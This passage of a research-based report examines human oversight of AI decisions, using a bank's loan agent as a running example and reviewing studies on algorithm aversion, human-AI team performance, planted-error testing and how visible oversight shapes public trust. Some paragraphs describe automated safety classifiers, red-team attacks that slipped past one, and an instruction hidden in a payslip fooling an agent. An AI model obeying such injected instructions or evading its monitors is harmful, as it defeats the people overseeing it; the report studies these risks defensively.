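The professionals weren't deferring to the AI, so automation bias doesn't explain this result. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly higher grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following it. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

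Overseers can reject an AI's advice often and still pass on its bias. If a bank's clerks override a third of an agent's proposals, the bank would need to check which ones they override, and whether applicants are treated better as a result, before concluding that the clerks are catching the agent's mistakes.

The experiment may exaggerate the problem because the researchers paid the professionals according to how well a chosen applicant had performed, and paid nothing for fairness. Real lenders have similar incentives, however. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override an AI. In *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's EU Policy Lab recommends such guidance, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and giving decision-makers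 data on their own possible biases.

### Whether a person and an AI decide better together

A clerk and an agent might correct each other's mistakes even if each misses some errors. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

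| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with an AI's help than without it, but the two together did worse than the better of them alone. This shortfall occurred mainly in tasks where people chose among fixed options, such as approving or rejecting a loan.

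In one experiment, people had to recognise fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they were right only 69% of the time. In another, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to ignore the AI.

If a bank's loan agent predicts defaults better than its clerks do, letting the clerks change any decision they like will probably make predictions worse on average. That doesn't justify removing the clerks, because the bank also wants them to catch rare and serious errors, such as a refusal based on somebody else's debts. Average accuracy over many ordinary cases is a poor measure of how well they would do that.

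*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, so the analysis may contain mistakes.

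Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This finding comes from an exploratory comparison between studies, so other differences between the studies may explain it. It would still be sensible for the bank to try this, for example by having the agent do the arithmetic and compare documents while the clerk telephones applicants with unusual circumstances.

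Most of these experiments also gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found only 10 in which participants were told whether their decisions were correct. When people got AI explanations without this feedback, the human and AI together clearly did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), but this estimate is uncertain and no study had deliberately varied the feedback.

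Loan officers are badly placed to learn in this way, because defaults appear late and only among the applicants they approved.

### Reviewing fewer cases properly

The simplest remedy is to ask people for fewer decisions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, Microsoft has argued that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person. In Anthropic's February study, only 0.8% of the agents' actions appeared irreversible, or about 80 in 10,000. A person could examine those 80 carefully, and the bank could correct mistakes among the rest later if somebody found them.

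The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage with requests that are occasional and readable. Users may reject a plan because they want something else, so the rate doesn't show that they catch more dangers this way. The testers' poor results at the start of a session also suggest that making fewer requests won't be enough if each is still a line of code with a button.

Choosing which cases people should review is harder. If the agent refers only the cases it is unsure about, nobody will see its confident mistakes. Sterz and colleagues describe a more careful method, in which the AI proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the AI decides, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. This has improved accuracy on some tasks, but the set can still leave out the right answer. The bank should therefore also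 have people review a random sample of the cases the AI decides alone.

The bank may not need to reduce the number of refusals it reviews. Five minutes for each of the 67 would take about five and a half hours a day, which is less than one full-time job. Reviewing fewer would save part of a salary, but the unreviewed refusals would then be fully automated, and the bank would have to meet the GDPR's conditions for that.

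Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone recheck long runs of approvals. Both take little effort, but the researchers didn't test whether either helps.

### Planting errors

Anthropic's test also showed how to measure oversight. The bank can do the same by adding wrong proposals to the clerks' queue, such as a refusal based on another person's debt. It must use invented applicants or make sure that any error a clerk approves is stopped before it takes effect. It should tell the clerks that it runs these tests, but not when. The draft European standard has a clause on testing for automation bias, so vendors may eventually have to support such tests.

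Suppose a bank plants 20 errors in an agent's work and its clerks catch 12, or 60%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%, which is too wide to show whether the clerks catch most errors. If they catch 60 of 100, the interval narrows to about 50% to 70%. The bank should combine results from several months or several clerks before it draws conclusions.

The bank can also use the catch rate to estimate how many real errors got through. If the clerks found 30 real errors in the same period and their catch rate was 60%, there were probably about 30 / 0.6 = 50 in total, so they missed about 20. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. If the bank plants only obvious mistakes, it will overestimate the clerks' catch rate for real errors and so underestimate how many they miss.

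The case for using planted errors to measure how well people catch mistakes is stronger than the evidence that they make people more vigilant. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which training with a system's errors helped people recognise such errors later. Planted cases also have known answers, so the bank can tell a clerk the same day whether she was right. That would give her some of the feedback that Berger and colleagues found missing, although nobody has shown that it works for loan officers.

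### Deciding before seeing the agent's answer

Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case before they decide seems to partly counter the influence of the AI's answer, though people like such systems less. They also suggest showing the AI's output only after the person has reached a judgement, which prevents the output from influencing that judgement.

It takes longer because the clerk has to read the whole file. The bank could do this for a random 5% of the proposed refusals, or about three a day, and have a second clerk look at any disagreement. For the other cases, it could at least show the clerk the applicant's documents before the agent's recommendation.

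An independent judgement can still be biased. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals' own preferences about gender and nationality influenced their choices about as much with either AI as without one. The bank should compare the clerks' independent decisions across groups of applicants, as it does with the agent's decisions.

### Automated reviewers, and who checks them

Of these remedies, automated review has the strongest direct evidence. The classifier caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, and its performance didn't decline as sessions got longer. But this evidence comes from coding, where many dangerous actions can be recognised from the command itself.

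Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't see the results of the agent's tools, to guard against prompt injection. In a bank, a reviewer with this design couldn't check whether a debt cited in the agent's refusal appears in the credit file. If the bank gave the reviewer the file and the applicant's documents, an instruction hidden in a payslip could fool both the agent and the reviewer. For checks that the bank can write as rules, ordinary code can compare the refusal with the bank's records without this risk.

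In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the earlier classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic said the earlier classifier was not a replacement for careful human review where the stakes are high, and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic was comparing against how people typically click through requests, and a well-trained clerk with five minutes per case might do much better than the testers.

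The reviewer also needs checking, preferably by someone other than its maker. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and gave Anthropic some of those that got past its classifier. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo retested it with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

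A good test also has to penalise unnecessary interventions. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), an AI supervisor watches an agent in a simulated office and decides whether to allow each irreversible action. The supervisor loses marks for allowing a mistake and for interfering with a run that would have succeeded.

A second AI that checks the first reviewer would itself need checking, especially if both use similar models and miss the same errors. The bank can instead send its planted errors through the whole system and record which ones the automated reviewer stops, which ones the clerk stops, and which reach the end. It should repeat this regularly with new cases. If the reviewer stops 170 of 200 planted errors in March and only 140 in April, the drop is very unlikely to be chance, and the bank should ask the vendor what changed and return those cases to clerks until it gets an answer.

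## How visible human oversight changes end users' confidence

Visible oversight is human oversight that end users can see or are told about, whether or not it is effective. For example, a bank's refusal letter may say that a member of staff reviewed the application, but the applicant can't tell from this how many of the agent's mistakes the clerks catch. In some experiments, people became more confident in an AI system when they learned that a human was involved. In others, human involvement made no difference, or people trusted a professional less for using AI.

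### Whose confidence, and how to measure it

These experiments often treat people in very different positions as interchangeable. A bank clerk who uses the agent's recommendation can compare it with the file and change it. An applicant who needs the money can do neither. A member of the public who imagines being the clerk or the applicant has nothing at stake and knows only what he has read in a few sentences.

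Most of the evidence comes from people responding to invented cases, sometimes while playing a role such as a manager or a patient. None of the experiments below followed people whose applications a real AI system had rejected.

Some researchers measure confidence by asking people how much they trust a decision, and others by observing what people do. The results can differ, so a bank needs to know both. An applicant who says she distrusts the bank's agent may still apply, and one who says she trusts it may go to a competitor.

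### People who use an AI's advice

A hiring experiment gives the clearest example of a visible reviewer changing what people do. Zysk, Markus and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control*, asked 181 people to imagine leading a team with a job to fill. Each person read three applications in turn. For each one, they rated how well the applicant fitted the job, saw a recommendation from an AI system called TalentMatchPro, and then gave a final rating.

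The researchers measured how far people moved towards the recommendation, using a standard measure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose someone gives an applicant 60 points out of 100, then changes the score to 66 after the AI recommends 80. The weight of advice is (66 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.3, because the score moved 30% of the way to the AI's recommendation. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

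Participants were in one of four groups, which heard different things about who controlled the system:

| What people heard | Participants | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation comes from the AI system | 46 | 0.06 |
| The same, and they could set the system's priorities | 44 | 0.30 |
| It comes from a colleague who used the AI system | 47 | 0.25 |
| It comes from the AI system, and an experienced colleague has verified it | 44 | 0.33 |

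Based on the averages in the table, someone who started at 60 and saw a recommendation of 80 would end at about 61 in the first group and 67 in the last. The difference of 0.27 between these two groups' averages was the only one to meet the strict threshold of 0.0125 that the researchers had set to account for several comparisons (*p* = 0.011). Neither letting people set priorities (*p* = 0.023) nor having a colleague use the system (*p* = 0.068) produced a statistically significant gain.

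It would be a mistake to conclude that a colleague's check works better than direct control. The averages for those two groups were 0.33 and 0.30, and the researchers found no significant difference between direct control and the two groups with a colleague. The size of the gain from verification is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.47. (The published overall test also implies 187 participants instead of 181.)

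Weight of advice can exaggerate small changes. If someone starts at 78, sees a recommendation of 80 and drops to 74, their weight of advice is −2, although they moved only four points. The first group's standard deviation was 0.64, which is impossible for an average of 0.06 if every value lies between 0 and 1, so some people must have moved away from the advice or overshot it. A few extreme values can shift the average of a group of 46.

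The experiment involved no real AI system or colleague. The researchers wrote all the recommendations in advance, and the priorities people set had no effect. The experiment therefore measured only the effect of a sentence about verification, since no verification took place. It also didn't test whether the advice was good, so people who used it more didn't necessarily make better choices.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, measured uptake and accuracy. They asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American high school students had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and chose whether to get a prediction from a statistical model or from another person. They knew that both sources were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. In one version of the experiment, the prediction they received automatically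 became their answer, while in the other they could change it first.

People chose the model 66% of the time when they couldn't change its answer, and 7 percentage points more often when they could. They were also more confident in the predictions they submitted. But their changes raised the average error slightly, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. They adjusted 64% of the better predictions but only 60% of the worst ones, and made smaller adjustments to the worst ones.

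The loss of accuracy was small, and a bank's clerks might do better. The participants had no information that the model lacked and never learned whether they had been right, whereas a clerk can telephone an applicant or ask for another bank statement. The participants were themselves the "human in the loop", so the finding on uptake suggests that clerks will use an agent more willingly if they can change its answers. The experiment didn't test how an applicant would react to hearing that a clerk can do this.

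Correcting a system can reduce a person's trust in it. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) describes three experiments in which people gave feedback to a simulated AI. In one task, the AI drew boxes around objects in pictures. People who corrected the boxes trusted the AI less, and thought it less accurate, than people who only marked its answers as right or wrong. It made no difference whether they believed the AI was learning from them. Correcting the AI had no such effect when the task was to choose the words that best showed a text's topic, which is partly a matter of opinion.

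The same human oversight can lower a clerk's confidence in an AI agent and raise an applicant's. This may be partly because the clerk sees each mistake they correct, while the applicant hears only that a clerk has checked the decision. However, nobody has tested both groups on the same system.

### Compared with a machine alone

In *Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support*, Kares, König and colleagues (2023) asked 170 participants, most of them psychology students, to imagine that they managed a company's hiring. They received a shortlist of 12 of 103 applicants and could accept or reject it. The shortlist came from a human resources employee, an automated system, or "a cooperation" between the two.

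On a five-point scale, people who saw a gender-balanced shortlist trusted the automated system 0.72 points less than the employee. They trusted the employee and system together as much as the employee alone. When the researchers asked about each separately, people gave the employee and the system ratings similar to those each received when working alone. They may have seen the system as just a tool the employee was using.

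The difference in trust didn't show up in people's behaviour. They rejected 35.5% of the employee's shortlists, 38.7% of the system's and 36.7% of those the two produced together. But with around 50 or 60 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points.

Kares and colleagues repeated the experiment with 154 people and a different task, choosing employees for a bonus. They expected people to prefer a machine for this, because the task involves applying clear rules to figures such as revenue. People again trusted the machine less than a human, and trusted the two together about as much as a human alone. In both experiments, trust fell by around half a point when the shortlist contained mostly men, whoever had produced it, so a visible human didn't make people more forgiving of an apparently biased result.

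In *Trust in artificial intelligence*, Orbán and Stefkovics (2025) report a larger survey experiment in Hungary, which presented 2,100 people with hypothetical decisions about medical diagnosis, hiring, transport and financial investment. One group read about decisions with human involvement, and the other about decisions supported by an automated system. People considered the decisions with human involvement more trustworthy in every area except investment. The gap was smaller among people who understood AI well, worried little about privacy or had an open personality.

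The exception for investment may not extend to loans. An investor mainly wants a good return, but a loan applicant also wants the bank to treat her fairly, so her position is more like a job applicant's.

The best evidence on people subject to AI decisions comes from *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first interviewed 21 people who rented out property to tourists about an AI system that Amsterdam had proposed, but not used, to detect illegal holiday rentals. People like them could one day receive its warnings. The researchers then showed 223 other people a description of such a system. In one version, the AI examined a reported property and its result alone triggered a warning letter. In another, the AI flagged the property, and a civil servant evaluated the result and decided whether to send the letter.

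People rated the version with the civil servant as fairer, by 1.25 points on a seven-point scale. They also rated it higher on three qualities that psychologists use to describe trustworthiness: ability (competence at the task), integrity (keeping to acceptable principles) and benevolence (goodwill towards the person affected).

Ability and integrity seemed to account for the difference in fairness. Fairness ratings were 0.42 points higher on average for each extra point of ability, and 0.63 points higher for each extra point of integrity. Benevolence had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for the other two. On a scale from −3 to 3, benevolence averaged −0.49 with the civil servant and −1.68 for the AI alone, so people didn't think the city meant them well in either case. They did think that involving a civil servant made its decisions more competent and principled.

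The researchers also varied whether the AI applied fixed rules or calculated a probability, and whether it used public records or camera footage. Neither factor alone significantly affected perceived integrity, even though nearly all the interviewees had judged integrity by how the system reached its decisions.

An earlier experiment, closer to the bank's situation, found no evidence that human oversight made loan approvals seem fairer (Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues, 2023, *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*). In that experiment, a human supervised only the cases where the AI had low confidence in its answer. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that they found an effect in 2025 because a civil servant made every final decision and the AI only advised. They also measured perceptions of the decision-maker before asking about fairness, which may have contributed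 to the different result.

If the bank's agent decides most loan applications and refers only the uncertain ones to a clerk, this arrangement resembles the one that made no detectable difference.

### Compared with a human alone

Many people who deal with a bank, a doctor or a public office compare an AI-assisted service with the human one they are used to. Most experiments that make this comparison are about medicine, and their results are much less favourable to AI used alongside a human.

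In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people written answers to medical questions, for example about giving up smoking. Everyone read the same answers, but with a label attributing them to a doctor, an AI, or both. People rated the answers as more reliable and empathetic when they were labelled as a doctor's than when they were labelled as an AI's. Answers attributed to both scored no better than those attributed to an AI alone.

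The effects were small, at around 0.3 standard deviations. The researchers had generated the answers with ChatGPT, and a doctor had edited and checked them. People rated the advice lowest when it was accurately labelled as written with AI's help, and highest when they wrongly believed that AI hadn't been involved.

In the second of their two experiments, Reis and colleagues also measured behaviour. Participants said they were less willing to follow medical advice if AI had been involved. But when they could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice, 19.3% did so when the source was a doctor, 18.5% when it was AI, and 22.9% when it was a doctor and AI together. Neither of the AI groups differed significantly from the doctor group. Saving a link may show only curiosity about a service, rather than willingness to follow its medical advice.

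People can also trust a professional less when they're told that the professional uses AI. In *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, Chen and Cui (2025) described a doctor of average experience to 1,762 American adults and asked how likely they were to seek the doctor's help. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.50 among people told nothing about AI and 0.63 among those told that the doctor never used it. It was 0.34 among those told that the doctor used AI "such as ChatGPT" moderately, and 0.30 among those told that the doctor used it extensively. The groups told that the doctor used AI also trusted the doctor less, both as a professional and as a person.

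The main analysis combines the two groups without AI, so its estimate includes the extra appeal of a doctor who rules AI out. Compared with not mentioning AI, mentioning its use lowered people's intention to seek help by 0.16 to 0.20, still a large drop. How much the doctor used AI mattered far less than whether the description mentioned it. The name ChatGPT may have contributed by making people picture a doctor typing their symptoms into a public chatbot. The description also left out what the doctor did with the AI's answers.

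People can trust a doctor less for using AI, even if it's only for paperwork. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a doctor's trustworthiness at an average of 3.88 points when the description didn't mention AI, 3.66 when the doctor used AI for administration, and 3.62 when the doctor used it for diagnosis. Their willingness to make an appointment also fell, from 3.61 without any mention of AI to 3.32 for administration and 3.16 for diagnosis.

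Patients in the focus groups for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* generally said that their opinion of their doctor wouldn't change if the doctor used AI. Some said they would think more highly of a doctor who kept up with new technology. People may misjudge how they would react, but these patients were also thinking of doctors they knew, often after years of treatment, while the experiments described strangers. A bank's long-standing customers might similarly be less worried about its loan agent than first-time applicants.

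When people compare the alternatives, they prefer to have a human in charge. Kirchberger (2026), in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, asked 524 American adults which arrangement they would trust most for a complex diagnosis. Of these, 62.8% chose a doctor working alone, 26.7% chose a doctor who made a diagnosis and then used AI to confirm it, and only 7.8% chose an AI whose diagnosis a doctor then reviewed. The survey used a convenience sample, and because respondents could pick only one arrangement, those who chose the doctor alone might still accept the others. However, the arrangement chosen by 7.8% is similar to the one the loan department uses for refusals, where the agent proposes and the clerk reviews.

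### What the human does with the AI's output

In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) varied the doctor's role within a single experiment. Their participants, mostly Germans in their twenties, imagined four visits to an eye doctor. The AI highlighted features in the eye images and, in some versions, also suggested a diagnosis. The doctor always made the final decision.

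In the first of two experiments, with 489 people, a suggested diagnosis lowered trust in the doctor's decision from 5.37 to 5.00 on a seven-point scale, compared with highlighting alone. Many participants wrote that doctors might rely too heavily on the AI, and some wanted the doctor to reach a view before looking at its answer. The researchers tested this idea in the second experiment, with 570 people:

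| How the doctor used AI | Trust in the decision | Willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| It highlighted features, which the doctor viewed with the images | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| It highlighted features, which the doctor viewed after making an assessment | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| It suggested a diagnosis, which the doctor viewed with the images | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| It suggested a diagnosis, which the doctor viewed after making an assessment | 5.35 | 5.67 |

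A suggested diagnosis reduced trust only when the doctor saw it before forming an independent view. When the doctor made an assessment first, trust was about half a point higher and no longer significantly different from trust in a doctor who used highlighting. The doctor stated this first assessment aloud, which participants said was reassuring.

In this experiment, people also had more trust in a doctor who used AI highlighting than in one who used no AI. The first experiment found no significant difference between the two, so a bank shouldn't count on AI to increase trust in its decisions.

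Willingness to follow the advice changed less than trust. It didn't differ significantly between any of the groups in the first experiment, and in the second it fell clearly only when the doctor saw the AI's diagnosis alongside the images. All the invented patients had a worrying result that needed treatment, so participants may have followed the advice to be safe, even if they disliked how the doctor had reached it. Someone who urgently needs a loan may likewise accept the bank's offer even if she distrusts its agent.

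A clerk who opens a file and sees "Agent recommends refusal" is in the same position as the doctor who scored lowest. If the clerk decides before seeing the agent's answer, the bank can tell the applicant that. At about three refusals a day, as in the earlier example, the bank could truthfully say this to only a small share of applicants.

### How the results fit together

| Study | Human's role | Compared with a machine alone | Compared with a human alone |
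|---|---|---|---|
| Zysk and colleagues | A colleague verifies the AI's advice | People use the advice more | Not tested |
| Kares and colleagues | An employee cooperates with the AI | More trust, similar behaviour | About the same |
| Yurrita and colleagues | A civil servant evaluates the AI's result and decides | Seems fairer | Not tested |
| Yurrita Semperena and colleagues | A human supervises uncertain cases | No effect found | Not tested |
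| Reis and colleagues | A doctor works with an AI or revises its answers | About the same | Less trust |
| Chen and Cui | A doctor uses AI, with no further detail | Not tested | Less trust |
| Schaffernak and colleagues | A doctor uses AI in one of four ways | Not tested | Higher or lower, depending on the role |

Some of the conflict arises because studies use different baselines. Suppose people's average trust is 3.5 for a clerk, 3.0 for a clerk with an agent, and 2.5 for an agent alone. A researcher who compares the last two can correctly report that human oversight increases trust, and one who compares the first two that AI reduces it. A bank that has always used clerks should expect trust to fall when it introduces an agent, even if its oversight is excellent.

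The baseline can't explain all the variation in results. Kares et al. and Reis et al. both tested a human alone, a machine alone and the two combined. The combination did as well as the human in Kares et al., but no better than the machine in Reis et al.

The clarity of the human's role probably explains some of the remaining difference. Schaffernak and colleagues provide the strongest evidence because they changed only the role. Reis and colleagues also cite a study in which people trusted a human and an AI together more if they were assured that the human would remain in charge of the decision.

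But a clear role can't be the whole explanation either. The phrase "a cooperation" between an employee and a system is as vague as any description in the medical experiments, yet people trusted this arrangement as much as the employee alone. They were judging a shortlist that they could reject, while people in the medical experiments were judging health advice. The subject, the stakes and the participants' control over the result all differed, so these studies don't show how much each difference mattered.

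### Why a visible human might help

People might trust a decision more when a human oversees it because a person can correct the machine's errors, be held accountable, hear appeals or feel empathy. Researchers have tested some of these explanations much more than others.

The best-supported explanation is that a human can correct the AI's errors. Eight of the 21 property owners whom Yurrita and colleagues interviewed said that civil servants could do this. In the follow-up experiment, the decision-maker's perceived ability largely accounted for the link between a civil servant's involvement and perceived fairness. This evidence is partly correlational, because the researchers varied the decision-maker but only measured its perceived ability. People who already considered the process fair may have rated everything about it more highly. The eye doctor experiments come closer to a direct test,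 because trust rose when the doctor's procedure gave more protection against a wrong suggestion from the AI. But the experiments didn't vary how often the doctor caught a wrong suggestion.

None of the experiments here varied who would answer for a mistake, so they can't show whether accountability matters. The closest measure is integrity, which was strongly related to fairness in the holiday rental study. But a civil servant can seem principled without being personally responsible for a wrongful warning. To test accountability, a researcher could describe the same clerk and check to two groups, but tell only one group that the bank would compensate applicants for its errors.

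Yurrita Semperena and colleagues tested human oversight and the ability to contest a decision as separate features of the loan process. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reports that the ability to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, but that they found no evidence that human oversight did. For a bank, a working appeal process might therefore do more for applicants' confidence than telling them about a reviewer they never meet. The two are hard to separate in practice, because many people want to appeal to a person. Six of the property owners said that an AI couldn't take their circumstances into account or let them discuss and argue.

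Empathy affects how people see a decision-maker, but there is little evidence that it makes oversight reassuring. Reis and colleagues found that a doctor's advice seemed more empathetic than an AI's, but adding a doctor to the AI didn't make its advice seem more empathetic. In the study of holiday rentals, the civil servant made the process seem more benevolent, but this had no separate effect on how fair people thought it was. Empathy might matter more when a clerk tells a customer in person that the bank has refused her a loan, but none of these experiments tested that.

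### From advice to agents

Very little of this evidence concerns AI agents that act on their own. The systems in these experiments recommended a job applicant, predicted a test score, answered a medical question or analysed an image. Each produced one result for a person to use. The version of the holiday rental system that sent warning letters without a civil servant came closest to being an agent, but it followed a fixed procedure and existed only as a description.

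An agent's work is harder to oversee and to describe. The loan agent chooses which records to fetch, may ask the applicant questions, and can change its plan halfway through. The bank could write that "our staff oversee the process" whether a clerk approves every step or only reviews a sample afterwards. No experiment here compared how applicants react to these arrangements, or followed people who dealt with the same system for months, as a bank's customers would. Zysk and colleagues' participants received only three recommendations.

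The experiments also leave out the moment when an applicant learns her own result. Yurrita and colleagues wrote their description in the third person so that participants' own success or failure wouldn't affect their answers. That suited their purpose, but a real applicant learns about the clerk in the same letter that gives her the result. If the bank has refused her, her disappointment may outweigh anything she reads about oversight.

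The bank could fill some of these gaps with its own trial of two versions of its application page. Both would describe the process truthfully and disclose the agent, as EU law will require. The first would say only that staff oversee the agent. The second would say that a clerk reads every proposed refusal and can overturn it, and would explain how to contest the result. If 780 of 1,000 people who saw the first version completed their application, compared with 820 of 1,000 who saw the second, the difference would be 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 7.5. In that case, the clearer description probably helps, though perhaps only slightly.

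The bank should also record how many refused applicants contest the decision, but that figure is harder to interpret. If fewer people contest it after the second version, that could mean they found the refusal fair or assumed the clerk had already found any mistake.

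## When visible oversight creates unwarranted trust

Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Johann Laux warn in In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for a psychology magazine, that human oversight can lead people to trust AI more than it deserves. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Showing people that a human is involved can raise their confidence in an AI system.
2. Their confidence can rise even if the human doesn't catch the system's errors.
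3. Human overseers often miss errors.
4. So visible oversight can raise trust without making the system more trustworthy.

One paper uses two imaginary hospitals to show how visible oversight can create unwarranted trust. At AutoMedica, an AI called DocBot writes the patients' treatment plans. BetterTogether uses the same AI, but a doctor reviews each plan and may change it. Many people would prefer BetterTogether, but whether they should depends on whether the doctor's review improves the plans.

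### How far the evidence supports the argument

Experiments give mixed evidence that having a human involved makes people more willing to adopt AI, although the In-Mind article calls the evidence strong. The article cites two works to show that people are more comfortable when a human is involved. In one of them, by Reis and colleagues, medical advice attributed to a doctor and an AI together scored no better than advice attributed to an AI alone. Other experiments did find a gain, including the one on illegal holiday rentals. In *Ties of Trust* (2025), people rated ChatGPT's results as more accurate when humans had validated them. A visible human can therefore raise confidence, which is enough for the argument here, but a bank can't count on that effect.

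Confidence can rise without anyone catching errors, since many of these experiments had no real overseer. In the hiring experiment by Zysk and colleagues, people followed the AI's advice more when they read that a colleague had verified it, though none had. But participants weren't told how good the checking was, and many probably assumed it was competent. We don't know whether they would have stayed as confident if they had learned that the colleague missed most mistakes. People do pay some attention to how the human works, since they trusted an eye doctor more if she made her own assessment before seeing the AI's diagnosis.

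There is plenty of evidence that overseers miss errors. In Anthropic's test, for example, people blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) also found that incorrect AI support affected people's judgements of defendants in simulated criminal cases.

A benefits system in Michigan suggests that human reviewers can still make a large difference. The system, MIDAS, accused people of unemployment fraud without human involvement and, if they didn't respond, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, also without human involvement. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that an audit found 93% of these accusations to be wrong, compared with 44% where a human had reviewed the case. The reviewers probably helped, although they may have handled different kinds of case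 and they still let through many false accusations.

An overseer who misses most errors may therefore still make the system somewhat more trustworthy. If the loan agent wrongly proposed to refuse 80 people a year and a clerk caught 14% of these errors, about 11 people would get a loan they deserved. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also describes a systemic layer of oversight, in which staff monitor results across many decisions and redesign or retrain the AI. A bank could do this well even if its clerks were poor at spotting individual mistakes.

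The premises therefore support only the conclusion that visible oversight can raise trust more than it raises trustworthiness. The overseer would fail to raise trustworthiness only by catching nothing or doing as much harm as good. This can happen. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, letting people adjust predictions raised their confidence from 41 to 48 out of 100 but made the predictions slightly less accurate, although these people were doing the overseeing themselves. None of these experiments measured both an applicant's confidence and the performance of the overseer who inspired it.

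### Changing what the doctor can do

Suppose the doctor at BetterTogether has no authority to change DocBot's plans. Patients then get the same treatment as at AutoMedica, even if she spots every mistake. If they trust BetterTogether more because they think a doctor can correct the AI, their extra trust is unwarranted.

Now suppose she can change the plans but can't explain how DocBot produced them. She may still notice that a plan includes a drug the patient is allergic to, and remove it. It would be reasonable for patients to expect fewer mistakes, but not for them to expect her to explain why DocBot chose their treatment.

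A doctor with full authority can also make results worse. In the In-Mind article's example, DocBot is right in 90% of cases and doctors in 80%. Among 1,000 patients, DocBot would get 100 wrong. If the doctor corrects 50 of these but changes 90 of the 900 correct plans to wrong ones, only 860 patients get the right plan, 40 fewer than at AutoMedica. To avoid doing worse than DocBot, she could spoil at most 50 correct plans, or about 5.6% of them. She could still improve on DocBot if she and the AI tended to be wrong about different patients and she knew when to defer to it. Patients can't tell from her presence whether she knows when to defer.

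However, an unearned rise in trust isn't always harmful. Suppose patients wrongly believe that DocBot makes mistakes half the time, so many of them refuse treatment they need. A doctor with no power over DocBot's treatment plans might save lives by persuading them to accept it. But the doctor would be just as reassuring if an update made DocBot much worse, and patients would then accept bad treatment. Publishing DocBot's results would correct the misunderstanding and also warn patients if the results got worse.

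### What a human is for besides accuracy

A defender of human oversight could also reply that it shouldn't be judged on accuracy alone. Crootof and colleagues list nine purposes a human can serve, several of which have little to do with accuracy. They suggest that a human judge might be worth keeping in criminal sentencing even if software could predict reoffending better.

The table applies their list to a bank clerk who has no power to change the agent's decisions.

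| Purpose | What the clerk would do | Possible without authority? |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Overturn a wrongful refusal | No |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the agent when it fails | No |
| Justification | Give the applicant reasons | Yes, if she can see how the agent decided |
| Dignity | Treat the applicant as a person and not as data | Disputed |
| Accountability | Answer for the decision | Only by taking blame for something she couldn't control |
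| Standing in | Show that the bank has done something about the risks | Yes |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Yes, if the agent has to wait for her |
| Keeping a job | Stay employed | Yes |
| Interface | Help applicants use the system and understand the result | Yes |

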